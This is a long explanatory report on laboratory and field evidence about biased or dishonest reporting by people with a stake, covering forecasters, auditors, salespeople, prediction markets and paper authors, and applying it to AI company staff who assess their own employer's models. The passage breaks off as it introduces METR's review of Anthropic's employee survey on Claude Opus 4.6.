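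For an overseer with no stake, the practical lesson is to pay for accuracy, say plainly that honest answers earn the most, and give the formula to anyone who asks. Only one of the 60 participants who saw no numbers asked for it. But an overseer who sees her payments every quarter will gradually learn the formula, as the participants with feedback did.

This experiment did not test the harder case of an overseer with a stake in the outcome, because the participants in Pittsburgh didn't care which urn the computer had picked. Someone who badly wants a model released may want to know how much a false report would cost her, and if the company won't say, she may guess that it costs very little. She also needs to know that the company will compensate her for the decision, because otherwise the compensation can't remove her reason to lie. The company could explain the compensation in full and leave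 out the details of the accuracy score.

### From students to expert overseers

Most of these experiments used students, who had no career at risk and usually dealt with strangers. Their results are a reasonable guide to whether a payment rule is confusing, because although experts may be better with numbers, they also have a harder task than the students, who only had to repeat a probability they had just been told. The results are a poorer guide to how much professionals lie, because training and reputation could make an overseer more honest, while loyalty to an employer could make her less so. Davis, DeZoort and Kopp (2006) studied management accountants under pressure to obey a superior and found that almost half created budgetary slack in violation of an explicit company policy. Those who did felt less responsible for the budget than those who refused.

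Small stakes are a bigger limitation. A manager in Church and colleagues' first experiment could gain at most about $17 from padding, and Scheele estimated that the dislike of lying was worth about a fifth of a euro cent per unit. An overseer may have her salary or $1 million in shares at stake. If her dislike of lying is worth a fixed amount of money, it will hardly matter at that scale, but if it grows with the size of the lie's consequences, it might still deter her. Neither experiment varied the stakes enough to show which is true.

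Participants also had little money to lose by misreporting. In Pittsburgh, a participant who misreported a probability by ten points lost 8 cents on average. A larger prize might have made people think harder, but it would not have changed the pairs of chances that misled them.

Experimenters also know the truth, which lets them measure lying. The managers in Church and colleagues' experiment saw the exact cost, and the sales players in Scheele's saw the exact expected demand. A real representative has only a vague sense of whether the hospital order will come, and nobody else can see what she believes, so her low forecast may be a lie or a motivated belief. The experiments on slack and forecast penalties leave little room for motivated belief, because it is hard to deceive oneself about a printed number.

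## Laboratory experiments on judgment bent by self-interest

A scoring rule does not by itself correct a motivated belief. If the sales representative has convinced herself that the hospital order has a 50% chance of coming through, she will report 50% however much the company pays for accuracy, unless the money makes her re-examine the evidence.

Experimenters can distinguish a belief biased by self-interest from a lie by giving everyone the same evidence, randomly assigning people to opposite sides, and paying them for accurate predictions. Anyone who knowingly slants a prediction can earn more by stopping, so if the two sides' predictions still differ on average, at least one side probably has a biased belief.

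### The same evidence read from opposite sides

The best-known experiments use a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), one participant played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and another played the defendant. Both read the same case file and predicted what a judge had awarded on the same facts (the actual award was $30,560), with a bonus if they came close. They then tried to settle out of court. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that across the series of experiments with this case, plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as defendants'.

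The bonus for accurate predictions may have been too small to matter. In a 1993 version it was at most $1, while up to $10 depended on the negotiation. Participants also had to argue their side afterwards, so they may have read the file looking for arguments to use and then based their predictions on what they remembered.

Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, removed the negotiation and paid only for accuracy. They asked 149 students in Bonn to act as interns for the prosecution or the defence in the trial of a man accused of robbing his employer's safe. The students spent 20 minutes sketching a speech for their side. Their role then ended, and they could earn €5 by correctly predicting how real judges had decided the case. Of the prosecution's interns, 64% predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the defence's.

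Before they had a role, the students had rated the same kinds of evidence in stories about everyday life, and they rated it again at the end. They mostly lowered their ratings of evidence that hurt their side. On a scale from −500 to 500, the prosecution's interns lowered their ratings of evidence for innocence by 125 points on average, but raised their ratings of evidence for guilt by only about 10. These changes statistically accounted for the effect of the role on predictions, while the students' choice of documents to look up again did not.

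Legal training doesn't seem to prevent the bias. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, collected predictions from 391 students at two leading American law schools after a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. Half of those who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had represented the defendant and 40% of those who had played a justice. Most had known their role for 40 minutes or less. They had no money at stake in the verdict and weren't paid for accuracy. Spamann notes that a gap of 30 percentage points is compatible with 70% of the students being unbiased, so we can't infer much about any one student from the average.

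### Private valuations by buyers' and sellers' agents

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied people who first advise a client and then have to be impartial, as auditors do. They first had 139 professional auditors read five accounting problems with no clear answer. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

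Two further experiments, with 112 members of the public in each, added payment for accuracy. In each group of four, one person played the buyer of a company, another played the seller, and the other two were their agents. All four read the same information. The agents first advised their clients openly, then wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the figure given by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Afterwards they estimated how much their role had influenced their valuation.

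| Experiment | Agent for | Average private valuation | How far agents thought their role had moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Buyer | $9.8 million | $0.1 million down |
| First | Seller | $17.6 million | $0.9 million up |
| Second | Buyer | $11.3 million | $0.6 million down |
| Second | Seller | $16.5 million | $1.1 million up |

The agents knew that their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much, so they couldn't correct for it even when correcting would have earned them money.

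In the first of these experiments, some agents received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some whatever future business their client chose to give them. The method of payment made no significant difference to their private valuations, but there were only about nine agents for each combination of side and payment, so the experiment could have missed anything short of a large difference. The valuations of agents on the flat fee still favored their clients, even though these agents gained nothing from a high or low price. Similarly, if a developer cancelled an employee's financial gain from a release, her judgment might still be biased by the months she had spent on the team that built the model.

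The two sides' biases nearly canceled out. The midpoint between their average valuations was $13.7 million in the first experiment and $13.9 million in the second, close to the professors' $14 million. A company that can find people with opposite loyalties may do better to average their private estimates than to ask either to be neutral. But it can't count on the biases canceling out, because one may be stronger than the other.

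### Wishful thinking and the size of the accuracy bonus

The agents had given partisan advice before writing down their private valuations, so their own arguments may have influenced them. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, tested people who had nobody to argue for. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to forecast a later price, which could range from £4,000 to £16,000. Half were "Farmers", who earned more if the price was high, and half were "Bakers", who earned more if it was low. Both groups also received a bonus for accuracy.

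Farmers' forecasts were £452 higher than Bakers' on average. This gap is under 4% of the price range, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The figure excludes 13 students who admitted to skewing their forecasts on purpose, and including them reduces the gap to £390. Caution may have hidden some of the bias, since a cautious Farmer would forecast low to earn the bonus when her wheat sold badly. The 2013 version of *Wishful Thinking* argues that the result is cleaner than those of the lawsuit experiments because nobody had to prepare a case.

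Mayraz wanted to know whether a larger bonus would shrink the bias. In a model by Brunnermeier and Parker, people in effect choose how optimistic to be. They weigh the pleasure of looking forward to a good outcome against the cost of a bad forecast. In Mayraz's own model, people don't choose, and wanting something to be true simply makes it seem more likely. Suppose a Farmer's unbiased belief about the price is a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and she gains κ for each pound the price rises. The models predict that her forecast will be too high by

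cκσ²/α (Brunnermeier and Parker) or ψκσ² (Mayraz),

where α is the size of the accuracy bonus, and c and ψ are constants that depend on the person. Mayraz gets his formula by multiplying the probability of each price x by e^(ψκx), which gives extra weight to the prices that pay her most and slides the whole bell curve upward.

The first model predicts that raising the bonus from £1 to £5 will cut the bias to a fifth of its size, and the second predicts no change. Mayraz ran sessions with maximum bonuses of £1, £2 and £5 and found no decrease in the bias. The data were consistent with the second prediction but not the first.

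Engel and Glöckner found a similar result when they raised their prize from €5 to €100. Students spent almost twice as long on their predictions, but the gap between prosecution and defence was 16 percentage points, compared with 14 with the €5 prize. Neither gap would be statistically significant at the 5% level on a two-sided test, though both are in the expected direction.

The increases were also smaller than they look. Engel and Glöckner paid the €100 to only one winner in ten, so a correct prediction was worth €10 on average, twice as much as before. Mayraz paid each student for only one of the twelve charts. A bonus worth a month's salary might make an overseer far more careful, but these results give a company no reason to expect that.

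Better evidence looks like a more promising way to reduce bias than higher pay. Both formulas contain σ², so halving a person's uncertainty should cut her bias to a quarter. Mayraz did find a larger bias on charts that students were less sure about, although he didn't test the exact formula. For the hospital order, the company might reduce bias more by calling the hospital's purchasing department than by offering a larger accuracy payment.

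Confidence isn't a reliable sign that a forecaster is unbiased. Mayraz's more confident students were more biased. In Moore and colleagues' second experiment with agents, 57% of the agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% of the valuations were.

### Declaring the conflict

Most policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency*, in the hope that listeners will discount advice from someone with a stake in the outcome. Theory gives some reason to doubt that this works, since revealing an expert's bias can make her advice less informative, and the experiments give two more reasons.

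Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. They also found that disclosure can make the advice more biased. An adviser who expects her listener to discount her estimate has a reason to raise it first. She may also feel free to exaggerate because she has given fair warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied both mechanisms in further experiments.

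Together the two effects can leave the listener worse off. Suppose an adviser would exaggerate by 10 points if nobody knew about her conflict, and by 20 once she has declared it. If the listener deducts 5 points because of the declaration, his estimate is still 15 points too high, compared with 10 without it.

Later experiments disagree about how often this happens. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that feedback, sanctions and professional norms soften the harmful effects in some of them. Cain and Banker aren't persuaded by these results, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain co-wrote the original study, so he isn't neutral, but the objection is a good one in cases of motivated belief, where a sincere adviser shows no signs of lying and a listener who looks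 for them may come away reassured.

Reputation might keep advisers honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which agents told clients about the value of jars of coins and had an incentive to talk up one of the jars. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and that it may be unnecessary where agents compete for clients. An AI company's own staff don't compete for clients, so the developer can't assume that reputation alone will keep them honest.

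Declaring a financial interest still helps whoever assigns the work. A developer that knows which staff hold shares can give the release assessment to someone else, or pair a shareholder with a critic, before anyone has formed a view. If readers learn that the assessor owns shares only from a note on the finished assessment, they have to guess how much to discount it.

### Judging before the stake is known

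If bias enters while people weigh the evidence, having them weigh it before they know what they want it to show should reduce the bias. The 1995 lawsuit experiment tested this by telling some participants which side they were on only after they had read the file. These participants reached a settlement more often than those who knew from the start. Babcock and her colleagues thought this was because people who know their role interpret the file in their own favour as they read.

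*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements were again more common when participants learned their role late, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success. They also found that self-serving judgments about the legal arguments accounted for all of the reduction in settlements caused by knowing one's role, which supports the original explanation. Telling people their role late costs little, so a company can reasonably do it, but shouldn't expect it to do much on its own.

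Bias can remain after the stake is removed. Engel and Glöckner's students still made biased predictions after they had finished with their roles. An employee who sells her shares or changes teams the week before a release review may therefore keep the opinion she formed while she had a stake. A longer break might help, since Engel and Glöckner cite earlier research in which people's distorted ratings of evidence returned to normal after a while.

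Many overseers can't be kept from knowing their stake. A sales representative who has had a quota every quarter for ten years will assume that her forecast will set the next one, whatever the company tells her. Companies can sometimes hide whose work an overseer is judging instead. A developer could remove the names from test transcripts and mix its own model's answers with those of competitors, so that an employee doesn't know which harsh ratings will delay her company's release. None of these experiments tested this kind of blinding, and someone who has worked on a model for months may recognise its style.

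### Making the case against oneself

Telling people to be neutral is easier, but there is little evidence that it works. In two of the semesters, Spamann showed half the students a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among students who saw the reminder and 31 among other students who had received their roles in class. The 26-point estimate is imprecise, so the reminder could have had a sizeable effect, but the data provide no evidence that it did. In earlier experiments with the lawsuit, warning people about the bias changed neither their predictions nor their chance of settling. The people who were warned expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

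A more specific instruction worked much better. In the 1997 experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff gave the lawsuit to 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the judge's award.

| Average result | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
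| Legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Babcock and colleagues conclude that the students who made a list showed no self-serving bias. That is a little too strong, because with only 23 pairs in that group, the data are compatible with a remaining gap of more than $15,000. The instructions also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and defendants that awards are often higher, so some students may simply have adjusted their numbers accordingly. But plain warnings failed, which suggests that making the list caused at least part of the reduction in bias. Older research also supports this, since people became less overconfident after writing down arguments against their own predictions.

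Breaking the judgment into parts may help too. Spamann cites a 2018 study by Mark Schweizer in which the bias disappeared when people estimated each input to a probability calculation separately and then saw the result. For the hospital order, the company might ask the representative how often groups like this one order in a typical quarter, and how much more often they order when they have asked for a quotation. Because neither answer is itself the forecast, it is harder for the representative to lean toward a low one.

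The evidence that simply taking more time reduces the bias is weaker. In both of Engel and Glöckner's experiments with cash prizes, the faster half of the students showed the bias and the slower half showed no significant bias. But the students chose their own pace, and less biased people may just take longer to decide.

Nobody in these studies had a career or a fortune at stake, and lawyers still favour their own clients when they predict how cases will end, even though they weigh arguments on both sides for a living. Still, listing the reasons against one's preferred answer takes so little effort that it is worth trying. Before an employee who would gain from a model's release estimates its risk, the developer can ask her to write down the best reasons for thinking that it is unsafe. A worker who expects the model to replace her would write down the best reasons for thinking that it performs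 well. The developer has to know which answer each employee would prefer, but not how much she stands to gain, as it would with a compensation rule. The exercise doesn't protect against someone who is lying, because she can list trivial objections and report the number she had already decided on.

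## Field studies of forecasters, auditors and authors

Participants in the laboratory experiments rarely stood to gain more than a few dollars by misreporting. At work, people may have a commission, a promotion or a client to lose, and they have years to learn how their actions affect their pay. They are also harder to study, because researchers seldom know what a salesperson or an auditor really believed. Researchers have to look for signs of dishonesty, such as prices that fall just before a deadline, or get someone to measure the same thing again.

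### Salespeople and their commission plans

Software for large companies can take years to sell. Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, recalls from his time in the industry that salespeople care about almost nothing more than their commission formula. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading vendor that paid salespeople a higher commission rate as they sold more.

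Suppose a salesperson earns 2% on the first $1 million she sells in a quarter and 10% on anything above that. One customer is ready to pay $1 million this quarter, and another will pay $1 million next quarter. If she waits, she earns $20,000 on each sale. If she offers the second customer 10% off to sign now, she earns $20,000 on the first sale and $90,000 on the second. She gains $70,000, and the company gives up $100,000 in revenue to close the second sale a few weeks early.

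Larkin found that a vendor's salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. The mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue.

This is a problem for schemes that pay for accurate forecasts, which usually assume that the forecaster can't change the outcome. A representative who has forecast that the hospital won't order this quarter can make her forecast come true by asking it to sign in January. The vendor's sales records also become less useful for training, because an assistant trained on them would learn when salespeople need commission as well as when customers want software.

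Salespeople also use cruder methods. Gardner, Wong and Butler (2025), in *How Salespeople Game the System*, used interviews across several industries to identify eight common kinds of gaming, including sandbagging, falsified data and invented customers. Interviews can reveal these practices but are a poor way to measure how often they occur. Gardner and colleagues advise companies to look for gaming in their sales data and close the loopholes, but say some harmless gaming may be worth tolerating because stopping it would disrupt sales.

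The managers who set quotas may also have a stake. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used pay records from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to meeting their own quotas. These managers had a personal reason to keep poor performers and lower those workers' quotas. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13–15% of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers. A company that asks a representative's manager to check her forecast may therefore be adding a second interested party.

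The evidence so far comes from observing existing schemes, but Pierce, in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, reports a randomised trial at 294 car dealerships. Some received their sales bonuses in advance and had to repay them if they missed their targets, while others received the same bonuses afterwards. Prepayment reduced sales by an estimated 5% and cost $45 million in revenue over four months, even though people dislike losing money and might have sold more to avoid repaying it. Pierce attributes this at least partly to a stronger incentive to game the targets. In Scheele's laboratory experiment, students' dislike of penalties helped make their forecasts more accurate, but they had fewer ways than dealers to avoid a penalty without performing well.

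### Moving the forecast out of the sales department

A company can also change who is responsible for the forecast. In *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts*, Oliva and Watson (2009) followed a consumer-electronics firm they call Leitax, where sales, operations and finance had each been producing their own forecast. In a shorter 2006 article of the same title, they explain that departments differ in their incentives, their agendas and what they fail to notice, so a forecast can be wrong even if nobody slanted it.

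Leitax had people outside the departments with a stake run the forecasting process, and required those departments to support their views with evidence. INSEAD's *making the crowd wiser* uses the case to illustrate a general method, in which a company puts everyone's information into a common folder and then asks each expert for a forecast based only on its contents. In the running example, the representative would have to file the hospital's request for a quotation, and somebody in finance would then forecast from the same document. She could still leave the request out, but she couldn't lower the forecast just by sounding pessimistic.

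Oliva and Watson consider the change a success, but a single company without a comparison group is weak evidence, because a firm that reorganises its forecasting usually changes other things at the same time. Meetings between departments also don't always help. Goodwin and colleagues (2007) observed a pharmaceutical company that held regular formal meetings to adjust its statistical forecasts, and found that the added information brought slight benefits and often made the forecasts worse.

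### Company prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share pays $1 when a project finishes on time and trades at 60 cents, the price implies a 60% chance that the project will finish on time. Companies that run these markets for their employees hope to learn news that nobody wants to tell the boss. But the employees may want the boss to think that their own project is going well, and outsiders can't bet against them.

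*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed producer of basic materials. The prizes were small. Google spent $10,000 a quarter on a raffle, Ford gave out a few $100 gift certificates, and the third firm just publicised its best traders. The table uses figures from the paper's 2013 draft to compare market prices with expert estimates from about the same time.

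| Company and subject | Source of the expert estimate | Market's mean squared error, compared with the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly car sales | Official sales forecast | 26% lower |
| Google, demand for its products | Ranges set by an expert, such as the product's manager | 27% lower |
| Third firm, economic figures | Ranges set by an expert | 8% lower |
| Third firm, economic figures | Midpoint set by an expert | 9% lower |

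The markets did better in every comparison. The Ford result is the most impressive because the company relies on its official forecasts to plan production, but it covers only 78 forecasts and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The experts at the other two firms were only helping to set up the market, and may not have tried as hard.

The markets were also biased, mostly where the outcome would reflect on employees. In Google markets where one outcome was clearly better for the company, traders overpriced the best outcome by about 10 percentage points. The bias was much larger for questions about whether projects would finish on time. By the draft's estimates, shares in on-time completion that traded at 50% paid off only about a quarter of the time. Markets on product quality and demand showed no significant optimism, and those on outside news leaned toward pessimism. At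 the third firm, where employees bet on topics such as commodity prices and elections, there was almost no bias. When Ford's employees predicted how focus groups would react to proposed car features, they overpriced the features by about 11 points on average.

Google's records also show that members of a project's team and their friends, who made about 10% of the trades, were more likely than others to bet that the project would succeed. Newly hired employees were optimistic too. Experienced engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money on their trades.

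Some of the team members may have deliberately talked up their own projects, but other evidence suggests motivated belief or inexperience. When Google's share price rose by 2%, the prices of optimistic bets rose by 3 to 4 points relative to an average day, and the effect soon faded. Someone deliberately talking up a project would have no obvious reason to do it more on a day when the stock rose. Most of the new employees had come straight from university and may not have known how often deadlines slip. Cowgill and Zitzewitz think all of these causes contributed.

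The optimism at Google had essentially disappeared by the end of the two and a half years of data. Traders with a good record bet against it and profited, while those with a poor record tended to stop trading. Averaging people's forecasts leaves a shared bias untouched, but a market rewards anyone who notices the bias and bets against it. This correction requires enough traders who are both well informed and free of the bias. If only two people know about the hospital order and both want a low quota, nobody can profitably correct them.

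An internal prediction market also helps only if the company's managers want its forecasts. Google missed its goal of hiring a senior executive for a new project six quarters in a row. Traders in its internal market had expected this, and another executive joked at a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Google changed its plans and made the hire that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases at different companies in which senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it had forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. The executives may have preferred that nobody could measure a project's prospects in advance. They may also have had better reasons, such as the legal difficulties that arise when hundreds of employees learn of a failure before shareholders do. Google ran no markets on its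 advertising revenue. It later started a new internal market (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021, *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*).

### Forecasting contests

Public forecasting contests attract people with no stake in the events, and their organisers use scoring rules based on the theory of honest reporting. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that forecasters on these sites can still gain by misreporting their beliefs or keeping quiet.

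Prizes for the top few places can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose ten forecasters all think an event has a 70% chance, and the closest forecast wins a prize. If everyone reports 70%, each has a one in ten chance of winning. If one of them reports 75%, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance rises to 70%. The squared-error rule is proper, so reporting 70% would be her best choice if she were paid according to her score instead of for beating the others.

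Average scores also discourage people from answering uncertain questions. A forecaster with an average squared error of 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question on which the true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. If she knows that an event has a 30% chance, for example, her expected squared error on it is 0.21. A developer that ranked its risk assessors by average accuracy would therefore encourage them to avoid the dangers that are hardest to predict. It could prevent this by assigning the questions and requiring an answer to each.

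The timing of scoring can also distort forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen prove that the rule used by Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, is not proper, and that a forecaster can sometimes score better by reporting a probability much higher than she believes. On a similar site, one of the top 1% of forecasters was considering whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against one of three technology companies within four years. He said that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, whereas a "no" would probably come only after years, when he wouldn't care about his score. Similarly, an employee who estimates the risk of a slow-moving harm may have left the company before anyone can score her estimate.

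Contestants also have a reason to withhold what they know. In a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, the organisers eventually required each participant to write at least three comments. One leading forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time after realising that it was better not to share. A company that wants its experts to pool their evidence, as Leitax did, should therefore not make them compete for a prize.

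### Asking authors only to rank their own papers

Reviewers of academic papers disagree a great deal. After a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the organisers estimated that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Authors usually know more about their papers than reviewers do, but they want the papers accepted, so they would give them very high scores if a conference asked.

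Weijie Su's proposal, first set out in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021), is to ask an author with several papers only to rank them from best to worst. The conference then changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible to make them agree with her ranking. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the reviewers' scores, listed in the order of her ranking, it chooses new scores r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … that minimise

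(y₁ − r₁)² + (y₂ − r₂)² + …

In practice, this means averaging neighbouring scores that contradict her ranking. Statisticians call the procedure isotonic regression, so Su named the scheme the isotonic mechanism.

Suppose an author has three papers, A, B and C, which deserve scores of 8, 6 and 3. The reviewers give them 6, 8 and 3. The author honestly ranks them A, B, C. Because the reviewers scored B above A, the conference replaces both papers' scores with the average, 7. Those two scores were each off by 2 points and are now off by 1.

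To see whether she would rank honestly, suppose that the reviewers get everything right and she considers putting her worst paper first.

| Paper | Reviewers' score | Final score if she ranks A, B, C | Final score if she ranks C, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 5.67 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5.67 |

The scores total 17 in every column, so she can't raise them overall. A false ranking pulls them closer together, which is bad for her if she mainly wants an award. For example, if a paper's value to her is the square of its score, the honest ranking gives a total value of 109 and the false one gives 96. But if she wants as many acceptances as possible and the cutoff is 5.5, the honest ranking gets two papers accepted and the false one gets three. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) gives a similar example in which a strong paper raises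 two weak ones above the cutoff.

Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, proves that an author does best on average by ranking her papers honestly if she knows their correct order, the reviewers' errors follow the same random pattern for every paper, and each additional point on a paper is worth at least as much to her as the one before. He argues that the last condition is realistic because a talk at the conference brings only slightly more attention than a poster, whereas a best-paper award brings far more. Su also proves that, under these conditions, the only questions every such author would answer honestly are about which of her papers is better, so a conference can't ask for more than a ranking and can't ask an author with a single paper anything useful.

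The same idea could help the sales representative's company in a limited way. If the company already had a sales estimate for each of her customers, it could ask her to rank them by expected sales and adjust its estimates to fit. Her ranking could shift estimated sales from one customer to another but couldn't change the total, so she couldn't use it to lower her quota. For the same reason, the company couldn't use the ranking to learn that it should expect 120 units in total instead of 100.

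Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, tested the mechanism on data from another large machine-learning conference. They asked authors to rank their papers just after the submission deadline and received 1,342 rankings, covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions. For each paper, they picked one reviewer's score at random, adjusted it to fit the authors' rankings, and checked how well it predicted the average of the other reviewers' scores. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 23%, from 2.57 to 1.97.

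Some of that improvement may have come from the averaging rather than from what the authors knew. If two papers are about equally good, averaging their noisy scores makes both more accurate even if the ranking is random, and the gap in quality was often small. Authors' favourite papers scored only 0.3 points more than their least favourite on a ten-point scale. Citations are better evidence that authors know something reviewers don't. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the papers authors ranked highest received twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked lowest, and that higher-ranked papers were cited more even among papers with similar review scores.

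The experiment provides little evidence about honesty, because Su and colleagues had told the authors that the rankings would not affect any decisions. When asked whether they would give the same ranking if it affected decisions, 59.4% said they probably would. In their *Rejoinder* (2026) to comments on the experiment, Su, Zhang and colleagues accept that a professor might favour the paper of a student who is about to look for a job, and that authors could learn to manipulate the system over several years of conferences.

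After further trials in 2024 and 2025, ICML cautiously began using the rankings in 2026. If the adjusted score differs a lot from the reviewers' score, the conference flags the paper to the area chair, the senior academic who oversees its reviews. The chair can look again or call in another reviewer. Chairs don't learn whether the author thinks the score is too high or too low, so a flagged paper gets more scrutiny but not necessarily a better result.

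The conference gave up some protection against dishonesty. Most papers have several authors, and ICML adjusts the scores separately for each author's ranking and averages the results. Su and Su chose this method because it had reduced error the most in earlier trials, in which nobody had a reason to lie. Su and colleagues say that it doesn't generally guarantee honest rankings, unlike two alternatives they tested, which do so under certain conditions and reduced the error by 19% and 21%. Su and colleagues were running a randomised experiment at the 2026 conference on how the number of papers an author ranks affects the results, and planned to report on it later that year.

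### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the strongest field evidence, from a two-year randomised trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit each year. For each audit, an auditor visited the factory three times, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimneys, and reported to the regulator.

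Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Among other safeguards, an auditor could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing false reports. But a strict auditor could expect to lose customers. The factories in the trial's comparison group paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

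The trial covered 473 factories in two regions, and the researchers randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
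- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the trial, the engineers also made back-checks at factories under the ordinary system. The auditors of those factories had reported that only 7% exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors tended to report readings just inside the limit, which would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good.

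| Factories | Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Back-check readings in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones, because firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when working under the new one.

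Factories under the new system responded by polluting less, and six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group affect the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

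Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. When it began in the second year, auditors under the new system reported pollution about 0.26 standard deviations higher, though attributing the rise to accuracy pay assumes that nothing else changed then. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors who had recently had one reported more accurately at factories under the ordinary system, but not at those under the new one, where back-checks had been routine for nearly two years. The higher fee can't explain the results merely by making auditors richer, because audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra money in either case. It may have helped by giving them more to lose.

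The parts probably also depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency however often somebody checked their readings. If nobody checked, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. A developer or regulator that copied only the cheapest part, such as paying auditors from a central fund, shouldn't expect the same results.

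The trial is also better evidence about lying and laziness than about motivated belief, because an auditor either skips the sample, and so has no evidence to misjudge, or gets a number from a laboratory. The professional auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment were judging accounts with no clear right answer, and they leaned toward the client even though the client was imaginary. For auditors of AI companies, the closest equivalent to a pollution reading is a test that another team can repeat on the same model. That team can check whether the model gave dangerous instructions in 3% of attempts or 30%, but whether 3% is low enough is a matter of judgment.

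## Case reports: AI company staff judging their employer's models

Early in 2026 Anthropic needed to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could soon do the job of one of the company's own entry-level researchers. Such a model might speed up the development of its successors, and so bring dangerous capabilities before anyone was ready for them. This judgment was much harder to check than the work of Gujarat's pollution auditors, which engineers could check by taking a second sample from the same chimney. Opus 4.6 already scored near the top of most of Anthropic's tests for this ability, so the tests could no longer settle the question, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

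### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the survey participants believed the model met the threshold, and used this result to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, then obtained the survey questions and some details of how Anthropic had handled the answers. In May, it published its assessment, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

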